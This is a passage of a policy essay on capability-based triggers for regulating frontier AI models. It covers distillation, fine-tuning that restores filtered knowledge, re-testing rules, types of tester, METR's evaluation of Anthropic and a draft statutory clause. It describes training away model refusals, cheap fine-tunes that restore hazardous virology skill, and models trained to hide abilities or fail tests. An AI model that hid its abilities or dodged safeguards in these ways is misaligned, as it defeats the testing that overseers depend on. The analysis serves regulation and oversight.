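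Scores on many biology tests rose substantially. On written questions about the stages of making a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, and the retrained one beat the experts' score of about 20%. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding a browser, so the released model must already have had much of the ability. The same effort did little to improve hacking. The gain on professional-level contests was within the margin of error, and no version of the model could complete any of the simulated networks without hints.

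Fine-tuning can cost far less when the developer has only kept some data out of training. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of protein sequences with and without viral proteins. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins and about as good at predicting others. The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, matched its unfiltered counterpart after 12 to 20 hours on a single H100 chip, which cost $47 to $79.

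Some of the largest gains have come from developers' own reinforcement learning, which put o1 about 15 points above GPT-4o on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. A law that treated this kind of training as routine maintenance would not have required a new test after such a jump.

### Abilities that pass to another model

Distillation transfers some of a tested model's abilities to another model without changing the tested model. In a joint advisory of September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. The agencies said the companies had taken billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and that Moonshot, for example, had used output from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. The companies mainly wanted reasoning, software engineering and the ability to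 work as an agent, and the agencies think distillation saved them a great deal of time and money.

In February, Anthropic had reported 16 million such exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to the website Lawfare. The copying can also start quickly. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) says that MiniMax redirected its queries to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

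The advisory is better evidence for the scale of the copying than for its effect. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of the copied data, but SecureWorld notes that the agencies offer no independent accounting. The agencies also list GPT-5 as a source for DeepSeek's R1, but R1 was first released months before GPT-5, so the claim can only be about later versions of R1.

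Copying doesn't always work, either. When Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful hacking solutions from a forerunner of o3, its scores did not improve. White House official Michael Kratsios argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not last as American companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

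Even so, distillation is an easy way around a compute threshold. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer must count the computation that generates its private training data, but not the computation that trained the stronger model. Suppose a developer collects 10 billion tokens from a model with a trillion active parameters. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the developer must add

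2 × 10^12 × 10^10 = 2 × 10^22 operations

That is a five-hundredth of the EU's 10^25 threshold, although training the stronger model may have taken more than 10^26. The developer probably can't make this calculation, because American companies keep their parameter counts secret.

A capability test avoids the problem by measuring the new model directly, but somebody first has to know that the model needs testing. A law could therefore require a test for any model that a developer trained largely on the outputs of a covered model. The covered model's safeguards should keep most dangerous biology out of those outputs, so the new model might well be harmless in that respect. But the safeguards do little to keep out coding skill, which is most of what a hacker needs.

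### New tools and longer answers

A regulator who compares a model's weights before and after a change of scaffold will find no difference. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that a scaffolded system can be more capable than the bare model, and can also provide help that the model alone would have withheld. It cites BioVeil MATRIX, a study of AI agents for biology, as a direct demonstration.

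Using extra computation per answer takes money but hardly any skill. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) offers an explanation for earlier experimental findings that accuracy rises by about the same amount each time the computation grows tenfold. If the first tenfold increase adds eight points, the next adds about eight more but costs ten times as much. Few people would pay a thousand times the normal price for routine work, but an attacker might pay it for one important task.

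*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates how this could affect a compute threshold. An ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many times. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, but if they are roughly right, a model trained with a tenth of the compute set by the European threshold could match one at the American threshold.

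Extra tokens greatly improved results on the UK institute's cyber range, but Wallace and colleagues found much smaller gains with gpt-oss. Letting the model choose the best of several possible next steps raised its score on hacking contests by only a few points. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level problem to solve 75% of them at least once. An intruder who made that many attempts on a live network would probably be noticed.

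Many of gpt-oss's failures were basic, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a good approach too early. More attempts don't help much with such failures, whereas a model that plans well can make use of extra tokens. A regulator who measures the benefit of extra computation on one model therefore can't assume the same benefit for the next.

### The European one-third rule

Most laws on frontier models barely cover people who modify someone else's model. The EU has a rule for them, and since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models with fines (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026). Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of such a change is whether the modification used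 more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

Modifiers often don't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it. In that case they use a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it doesn't. The Commission chose a relative limit because the same fine-tuning data takes more computation to process in a larger model, so a fixed limit would have caught minor changes to large models and missed substantial changes to small ones.

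A modifier whose changes exceed the threshold has to document only those changes and the data used for them. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified model counts as having it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess the risks.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the limit is deliberately high so that most companies can adapt models without taking on a provider's duties. The Commission accepts that few modifications meet it today and expects more to do so as companies spend more on them. The limit is only an indicator. Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, notes that the Commission will judge case by case whether a change is significant, so it might still act on a small modification with a large effect, provided it finds out about it.

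A different rule covers changes by the original provider. Anything the provider does to a model after the main pretraining run begins counts as further development of the same model, even heavy reinforcement learning. But the provider of a model with systemic risk must assess those risks continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. A provider that has persuaded the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially.

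### A dangerous fine-tune far below the line

The protein experiment shows how far below one third a significant change can be. By the standard formula, pretraining the 3-billion-parameter model on 315 billion tokens took

6 × (3 × 10^9) × (3.15 × 10^11) ≈ 5.7 × 10^21 operations

The limit, a third of the original compute, is 1.9 × 10^21. Restoring the viral skill took at most 2.4 × 10^19, or 0.42% of the original compute, so the limit was about 80 times too high to catch it. The EU rule wouldn't apply to this model anyway, because it cannot write text and is too small to count as general-purpose.

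Suppose a company removes advanced virology from its training data, trains a language model with 100 billion active parameters on the remaining 50 trillion tokens, and publishes the weights. The training took 3 × 10^25 operations, so the limit for modifications is 10^25. Someone with a collection of virology papers then wants to put the missing knowledge back.

There are two ways to estimate how much fine-tuning that would take. Maiwald and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which up to 305 million tokens restored filtered knowledge in a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, at a cost of about $50. If the larger model needs the same number of tokens, the fine-tune takes 6 × 10^11 × 3.05 × 10^8 ≈ 1.8 × 10^20 operations. A more cautious estimate assumes it needs the same share of its original compute as the protein model did. The table gives the cost of both at the protein experiment's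 rate, about $3.30 for 10^18 operations.

| | Operations | Share of original | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of tokens | 1.8 × 10^20 | 0.0006% | $600 |
| Same share of compute | 1.3 × 10^23 | 0.42% | $420,000 |
| One-third limit | 10^25 | 33% | $33 million |

Even on the cautious assumption, the modifier stays far below the limit and does not become a provider by that measure. The modification could take more effort than this suggests, since good data may be hard to find and the person needs some skill in training models. A virology score would also be weak evidence of whether anyone could make a virus in a laboratory. But these obstacles have little to do with the number of operations.

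The Commission's reasoning may leave this risk with the company that published the model. The Commission set the limit at a third partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will affect systemic risk. That suggests the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones and include them in its own assessment. If so, the company in the example should have tried the $600 fine-tune itself before release.

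### What should set off a new test

Full tests are too expensive to repeat after every update, so a law has to state what triggers a new one. The simplest rule is to test at fixed intervals. A yearly test would also capture gains from better scaffolds that outsiders had built without telling the developer. But fixed intervals are too long for a service whose developer keeps replacing the model behind it. If such a service kept pace with the best models, its time horizon would grow by a factor of 2^(3/3.6) ≈ 1.8 even between quarterly tests.

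Anthropic's first policy required new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute. That works for a long training run, but the virology fine-tune adds less than 1% to the model's compute, so it would never trigger a test. Developers can express the gains from reinforcement learning and scaffolds as effective compute only after measuring how much the scores improved, so they would have to test the model to find out whether a test was required.

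New tools and new access are easier for a regulator to check, because a company knows when it has connected a model to something. For each hazard, the regulator could keep a short list of the connections that require a new test. Unrestricted internet access could require a new hacking test, for example, and a connection to a company that makes DNA to order could require a new biology test. Requiring a test for every new tool would be unworkable, because software companies add tools all the time.

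The remaining option is to run a short automatic test after every change and a full one only if the score jumps. With 200 tasks and a score near 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 points for each result and about 5 for the difference between two results. A rise of less than eight points could easily be luck (1.645 × 5 ≈ 8.2). A developer could make five updates that each add four points, and no single comparison would stand out even though the model had gained 20 points in total. The regulator can prevent this by comparing each version with the last one that had a full test, rather than with the version just before it.

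The short test also has to cover each hazard separately. In the protein experiment, a model with 650 million parameters got slightly worse at predicting ordinary proteins as it regained its skill with viral ones, so a test of general ability would have shown a small decline.

No single trigger for re-testing covers every change in the table. Short tests after each change to the weights and a full test at least once a year would catch most of the changes a developer makes and some of those outsiders make, but neither will detect a copy that someone has fine-tuned privately.

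### Weights, system or service

A law also has to specify what a test result applies to. If it applies to the weights, the regulator can identify the tested model exactly by a digital fingerprint of the file, and one result covers every identical copy. But giving the model a better scaffold or a hundred times as many tokens can make the result obsolete without changing the fingerprint.

The alternative is to regulate the deployed system, including the scaffold, the tools and the amount of computation. The deployed system is closer to what could cause harm, but there may be thousands of systems built on one model, and most are unremarkable. Testers could avoid most of the work by measuring the model once in a very strong setup, with specified tools and a token limit. A company whose system stayed within those limits could rely on the result, and a company that wanted to exceed them would have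 to pay for a new test. Aircraft certificates work somewhat like this, since they list which fuels an aircraft may use and at what temperatures.

Regulation could also apply to the service through which people use the model. The company that runs the service can monitor and limit each customer's computation, check customers' identities, and withdraw an update that causes problems. Ansari examined 20 ways of monitoring and controlling AI while people use it, and found that commercial products already contain the basic technology for 15 of them. None would be adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Such monitoring also intrudes on users' privacy more than oversight of a training run does.

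Under European guidance, responsibility for a modified model may depend on who has operational control over the resulting system as well as on the size of the change, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

Rules can cover both a model's weights and the service that runs it. It makes sense to run the first test on the weights, because they determine most of what any system built on them can do. Limits on tools and computation are better placed on the service, because its operator can enforce them and could otherwise multiply the computation used per answer. But rules that covered only the service would miss models that people run themselves.

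### When the weights are public

A developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them. Anyone with a copy can remove the filters around the model, and can usually train away its refusals cheaply, as OpenAI's staff did with gpt-oss. Withholding data from pretraining has resisted tampering better than any other safeguard so far, according to Maiwald and colleagues, but undoing it in their largest model still cost less than $80.

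Re-testing an open-weight model therefore can't lead to an update that everyone must install. The results can still be used to warn people who defend computer networks or screen DNA orders, and to inform the decision about the next release. Cloud companies can also refuse to run a dangerous version, and websites that host models can remove it, although neither step affects copies on private machines.

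Most of the testing for later changes to an open-weight model has to happen before release. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI accepts that tests of such a model should cover the ways a malicious group could feasibly modify it. Its safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the "High" threshold in biology or cybersecurity even after hostile fine-tuning.

OpenAI also considered what was already available. Another open-weight model scored about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, so releasing gpt-oss seemed to add little risk. Wallace and colleagues point out that this argument is not enough on its own, because a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level. An absolute limit would stop such a series at some point, even if every model in it passed a comparison with the one before.

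### A margin instead of repeated tests

Developers may object that constant re-testing is wasteful, and that a margin in the first test could replace it. Testers would measure the model with the best methods available, add an allowance for later improvement, and not re-test it if the total stayed below the limit. OpenAI did something close to this with gpt-oss when its staff looked for the worst that a well-funded attacker could do with the model and compared the result with a threshold.

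The argument is strongest for a model whose weights and tools stay fixed, and which the developer will retire fairly soon. Take the earlier example of a 50% limit, with six points for chance and ten points a year for better elicitation. The highest acceptable score is

50 − 6 − 10 × (years in use)

A model that will be in use for one year may score up to 34%, which seems reasonable and spares the developer a year of repeated tests. The limit falls to 14% for three years and to 4% for four, and hardly any useful model would meet the 4% limit. Improvement on a fixed model probably slows as people run out of new techniques, so the straight line overstates it over long periods. But open weights stay available indefinitely, and nobody knows where the improvement levels off.

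A margin also fails if the original score is zero. Gpt-oss completed none of the simulated networks without hints, but that result doesn't show how close it was to completing one. To measure that, testers would need to score the separate steps of an attack.

The allowance can also fail to cover new kinds of improvement, because testers base it on methods they know. An allowance based on the prompting methods of 2023 would not have covered what reinforcement learning added to OpenAI's models a year later. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged a similar gap in their own work. They had not tried giving gpt-oss the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its training data, which they thought might increase its abilities further. In the protein models, a comparable step almost completely reversed the effect of filtering.

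The allowance also covers only what outsiders do to the model. If the developer itself continues reinforcement learning, the first test no longer describes the model, and the developer has to measure it again. But a developer that kept its model 20 points under the limit could safely skip the full test after many small updates, while one that was two points under would need it nearly every time.

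## Who tests, and how the rule is enforced

An airline that doubts a delivery of fuel can have a laboratory test it and refuse the batch if it fails. That protects passengers too, because they and the airline both want good fuel. But the buyer of an AI model usually wants as much capability as possible, and the people an attack using the model would hurt have no part in the sale. Public authorities therefore have to do or arrange much of the checking that fuel buyers do for themselves.

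### Who has to notify

Under the EU AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that it will. California's SB 53 requires no such notice. A developer determines for itself that the law applies, then publishes its safety framework and transparency reports. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

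Both laws rely on the developer's own calculation of compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the UK and the United States all lacked an independent technical means of checking reported compute. The most available check is a cloud company's billing records, which show what chips a customer rented and for how long. But these records don't cover chips the developer owns, and a customer can split a training run between several cloud companies.

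Notification is harder under a capability trigger. A developer can calculate its compute in advance, but it can't know whether a model exceeds a limit on hacking ability until someone tests it. A developer that never runs the test has nothing to report. The duty to test therefore has to depend on something simpler, such as compute or research spending, and the duty to notify can then depend on the test result.

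### Four kinds of tester

| Tester | Independence | Skill | Cost | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | None | They know the model best | Lowest | Nothing leaves the company |
| An auditor the developer hires | Weak if the developer can choose another next year | Varies widely | The developer pays a fee | Depends on the contract |
| Embedded evaluators | Depends on who can end their access | High, but few people qualify | Months of scarce experts' time | They see a great deal but may publish only part of it |
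| Government testers | Independent of the company, less so of politicians | High in some agencies, which struggle to match industry pay | Taxpayers pay | They can use classified information |

Self-testing is cheap and gives the best chance of good elicitation, but outsiders can't tell how hard the staff tried or how well they reasoned. METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report on automated AI research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR found that the argument relied on a weak staff survey and did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. Anthropic had invited this criticism, which a company that kept its reasoning private would not have received.

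An outside auditor hired by the company it audits may report favorable results in order to be hired again. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where each plant normally chose and paid its own pollution auditor. Those auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and re-measured some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited cut pollution. An AI law could copy all three changes cheaply, although re-measuring would require a second team with enough skill to repeat the tests.

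In September, Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, while a bank cannot send its supervisors away. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and quotes METR's disclosure that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

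METR has published criticism of Anthropic more than once despite their ties. But Gyges is right about authority, and a voluntary arrangement can't solve that problem. A law could solve it by giving evaluators a right of access that only the regulator can end. The ties are harder to remove because most people who can do this work know each other.

Government testers can start with the authority to demand access to models, but so far only the EU's have it. The AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models for the European Commission, can demand documents, order access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release only when developers agree. Its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also relies on voluntary agreements, though it can test open-weight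 models without permission. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with American ones on 19 benchmarks.

Governments also hold knowledge that private testers can't have. Anthropic asked the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons to test its models' nuclear knowledge, because the facts needed to judge the answers are classified.

### The auditors due by December 31

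The six companies that signed the White House Accord in September promised four layers of checking: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Accord creates no legal duties. President Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

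The original text had no dates. In December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first board review by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

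It is also unclear what the auditors will measure the companies against. A financial auditor checks accounts against accounting rules, but the minimum standards for AI controls are due a month after the auditors start. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) worried about this in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Companies seldom make structured, standardized claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control.

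A capability definition would help with part of the problem by giving auditors claims they can check, such as "This model scores below 50% under version 3 of the hacking test." It would do little about Cotra's main concern, loss of control, because nobody has a comparable test for it.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic is the best public example of what high access can achieve. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic. The company supplied data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the compute used for each, along with internal models' benchmark scores and forecasts for a future model. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the evaluators still lacked unrestricted access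 to internal systems and unreleased models.

The access revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report that no outsider could have found. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less confidence that the speed-up was below a factor of two. It gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public.

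Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. But METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A table in the report describes which important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

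METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty, because they can't check whether another analyst would have drawn the same conclusion from the same data. Mowshowitz notes that the deletions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which bears on whether the acceleration will continue. He supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

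Redaction doesn't always remove so much. Earlier in 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents inside the companies might misbehave. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions it identifies, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Less may have been redacted because descriptions of agents misbehaving would help competitors less than details of how a company trains its models. If so, a score on a hacking test should be easier to publish than an estimate of the pace of research.

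In October, Anthropic gave a team of six from METR company hardware, office space and almost the same access as its own risk assessment staff. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) adds that the company cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. This does not settle how much of the underlying evidence METR can publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It also names the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and argues that an evaluator should hold no shares in the company it assesses.

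A law could deal with secrecy by giving the regulator the full evidence and the public the score, the test method and a description of anything withheld. Similarly, SB 53 already lets developers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents it requires, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

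Every outsider with access is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

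Skilled people may be scarcer than money. METR spent about 27 person-weeks (2.5 people × 11 weeks) on one question at one company. Studying the same question at all six Accord companies would take one person more than three years, and testing for hacking or biology capabilities would add to that.

### Amodei's proposals for a federal law

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out what he thinks federal legislation needs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the five elements:

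- mandatory risk assessments
- outside testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators with employee-like access
- a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement
- measures to pace frontier development

Amodei wants these requirements to be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. Under his proposal, a company that obeyed the law could still be sued for negligence, so a developer whose model scored just below the capability trigger would still have a financial reason to be careful. Mowshowitz agrees on both the minimum and the liability, although he considers Anthropic's own safety standards badly inadequate.

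The proposals go further than the bill Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that the draft would let the government block a release only if the model risked causing $1 billion in damage or killing or injuring more than 50 people. No test measures how many people a model would kill, so an agency would have to forecast casualties from a score on a cyber range, and the developer's lawyers could challenge every step of that reasoning.

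Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't affect their independence. Registration alone wouldn't establish that evaluators are competent. New Zealand's private building certifiers show the danger. Anthropic's June framework had a stronger safeguard, a system for rating and assigning evaluators to stop companies from shopping for a lenient one, according to The Decoder. A similar system worked in Gujarat. The framework, summarized in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would also add regular risk reports and independent evaluation to the disclosures that California and New York already require.

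The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that OpenAI's own proposals specify how federal law would override state law in far more detail than how to measure models, where to set thresholds or who the assessors would be. Legislators would have to work out those last three parts, on which the rest depends.

### Fair notice

American courts won't let an agency punish a company that could not have known what the law required. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's reading of a rule on disposing of toxic chemicals, but canceled General Electric's fine because the rule's wording had not made that reading clear. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court threw out sanctions against broadcasters because the regulator had changed its policy on indecency after the broadcasts.

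A compute threshold passes this test easily. A standard such as "significantly help" a novice would be much less certain to pass, at least as the basis for a fine. The EU's comparison with the most advanced models would also be hard to defend in an American court if it included competitors' unreleased models, because a developer can't know their scores.

A capability law can give fair notice by publishing the test method, the limit and the decision rule before they take effect. The *General Electric* case also suggests how to treat honest mistakes. If a developer follows the published method and its model scores below the guard band, but later testing shows the model is above the limit, the law should cover the model from the day the regulator says so. The developer would owe no fine for the time before.

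### Who may update the test

An agency has to revise the tests as models improve, and Congress has to give it that authority. The Constitution requires Congress to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and courts have interpreted that requirement generously. In *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), the Supreme Court accepted an instruction to set air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health". It upheld another broad delegation in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

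Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. If a statute covered "dangerous" models without defining the term, a judge could decide what it meant. So the statute should name the hazards and expressly authorize the agency to choose the tests and set the limits for each.

California's legislature has kept the power to change SB 53's definitions. The state's Department of Technology reviews them every year but can only recommend changes. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's thresholds itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months.

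### A number in the statute, or a standard kept by experts

A number in a statute is clear, and a company can't get it changed quietly by lobbying a committee. But in a capability test, the number doesn't define a limit unless the method is also specified. If the law set the limit at 50% and let testers choose the tasks, they could move the real limit far by picking easier or harder ones.

In most American states, the legislature sets the drunk-driving limit at 0.08% alcohol in the blood, and a state agency decides which machines the police may use to measure it. This division works because a percentage of alcohol means the same thing on any accurate machine. But the meaning of a percentage of completed hacking tasks depends on the tasks, so whoever chooses them also helps to set the limit.

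The alternative is to leave both to a technical body like ASTM, whose members include engineers who know the subject and can revise a method within months. The obvious objection is industry capture, which has happened at standards bodies. When the National Fire Protection Association was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring, makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court let a plastic pipe maker's antitrust award stand in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988).

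ASTM guards against this by capping producers' votes on a committee at the combined votes of users and other members. For jet fuel, users include airlines and engine makers, which have the money and expertise to oppose the refiners. The public that an AI-assisted attack would harm has no representatives with comparable money and expertise. A committee on AI tests would therefore need to pay people such as network defenders and public health officials to serve on it, and the agency should have the final vote.

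Drift is harder to notice than capture. Each revision of a test may be sensible, but after ten revisions the limit may correspond to a level of capability that no legislator chose. The committee can detect drift by running the old and new versions on the same stored models. If a model that scored 50% on the old test scores 42% on the new one, a limit left at 50% is now looser, and the agency has to decide openly whether it wants that.

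Federal rules also make it hard for an agency to leave updates entirely to a private body. When an agency adopts an outside standard by reference, it adopts one edition, and later editions have no legal force until the agency approves them. D1655 has had several editions in a single year. If an AI test changed as often, the agency would constantly be approving new editions, unless the rule fixed the main features of the method and let the agency replace individual tasks without a new rulemaking.

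### Tests that must stay secret

The method for measuring jet fuel's freezing point is public, and knowing it doesn't help a refiner make bad fuel pass. But a developer that knows the questions in an AI test can train its model on them, or train it to fail them. Some questions about pathogens would also be dangerous to publish.

Secrecy conflicts with the developer's right to challenge a result. In *Portland Cement v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a federal appeals court sent emission limits back to the Environmental Protection Agency partly because the agency had not disclosed details of the tests behind them in time for companies to comment. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the same court held that a Chinese-owned wind farm company was entitled to see and rebut the unclassified evidence behind a national security order against it, but not the classified evidence.

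These cases suggest publishing everything except the actual test questions. The developer would know the subjects, tools, token budget, scoring and decision rule, and would have harmless sample tasks to practice on. If it disputed a score, its experts could examine the questions under a confidentiality order. New Jersey handled the secret source code of a breath-testing machine in much this way. In *State v. Chun* (2008), after experts for both sides had inspected the code, the state's highest court accepted the machine's readings and ordered corrections.

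The location of the test is also a problem. If testers run the model on the developer's computers, the developer can record the questions. If they take a copy of the model away, they have to guard a very valuable file. The simplest solution is to test on the developer's computers and use each set of questions only once. Replacing written questions after each test is affordable, but replacing a 32-step cyber range is expensive.

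### When the developer disputes the score

Fuel suppliers keep a sample of each batch so that a laboratory can test it again if something goes wrong. This practice transfers well to AI because a stored model doesn't age. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. The developer could store the file securely while the regulator kept a digital fingerprint of it, which would reveal any substitution. The archive also needs to include the scaffold, standing instructions and software settings from the test.

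In a dispute, a second laboratory would test the stored model on fresh tasks. The fuel industry relies on accredited laboratories, which regularly show that they can correctly test samples whose properties are already known. AI testing laboratories could do the same with password-locked models, which researchers have trained to hide an ability. A laboratory that failed to uncover the hidden ability should not certify that other models lack one.

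Two other parts of fuel testing don't transfer to AI. A laboratory can test a can of kerosene without the seller's help, but testers of an unreleased model need the developer's cooperation or a legal order. ASTM can name a referee method to settle disputes because chemists agree on what a freezing point is, whereas experts still disagree about how to test AI models. Until they agree, accreditation has limited value, because it shows only that a laboratory follows a method properly.

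If the second test doesn't end the dispute, the case goes to court. American judges don't usually redo an agency's science, and in *Baltimore Gas v. NRDC* (1983) the Supreme Court told them to be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Judges do check whether the agency followed its own rules, considered contrary evidence and explained its decision. An agency could defend a score under that review if it had kept the model, the tasks, every answer and the reasons for each grade. It would struggle if its evidence were as heavily redacted as METR's public report, unless the judge could see the full version.

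Court cases can last longer than a model stays in use, so the law must also settle whether the model is regulated in the meantime. The EU keeps a model covered until the provider persuades the Commission otherwise. If models were instead exempt until the regulator proved they were covered, a developer could avoid regulation by prolonging the case until it retired the model.

### What a breach costs

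SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue for it. The penalty applies to large developers that fail to publish a required document, report an incident or follow their own safety framework, or that make false statements about catastrophic risk. Singer and colleagues write in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* that under this approach, companies design their own risk management and the government checks their claims. They add that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

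The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for companies with turnover above €500 million. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, hundreds of times the Californian maximum for one violation. The Commission can also fine a provider that refuses access for an evaluation, restrict a model or order it off the market. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase these fines.

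A penalty of $1 million is too small to deter a company that would lose far more by delaying a release. But if a wrong score alone could cost hundreds of millions under a capability trigger, developers would have a strong incentive to test as little as possible and write nothing down. The heaviest penalties should therefore fall on concealment, such as skipping a required test, destroying a stored model or withholding a result. If a developer honestly reports a score of 46% and turns out to be wrong, it should have to add the missing safeguards. The large fine should apply if it had also run a better test, scored 58% and reported only the 46%.

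## A draft definition, tried on five models

A legislature that wanted a capability definition would have to put the filter, limits and tests into text that a developer could follow before training a model. The clause below illustrates one way to do that. No government has proposed it, and most of its numbers are invented.

> 1. Entry. A developer must run the short test for each capability in the table on any model that took more than 10^22 operations to train. If training took more than 10^25 operations, it must also run the full test for every capability. Otherwise, it must run the full test for any capability on which the model scores 20% or more in the short test. A developer with evidence that a model exceeds a limit must report it, whatever the model's size.
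> 2. Limits. A model is a covered model if it can complete at least 50% of the tasks for any one capability.
> 3. Method. For each capability, the agency publishes a test method that fixes the tools, tokens, attempts, fine-tuning and scoring.
> 4. Decision. A model that must take a full test counts as covered until it scores 34% or less.
> 5. Timing. The developer finishes the tests before its staff give the model real research or engineering work, and before outsiders can use it. Before publishing the weights, it repeats the tests on copies that it has fine-tuned for each capability.
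> 6. Re-testing. A result lasts one year and applies to the tested weights, tools and token limit. A developer that updates its model repeats the short tests, and repeats a full test if the score is 12 points above the last full result. Anyone who trains the model on material about a listed capability, or offers it with stronger tools or more tokens, repeats the full test for that capability.
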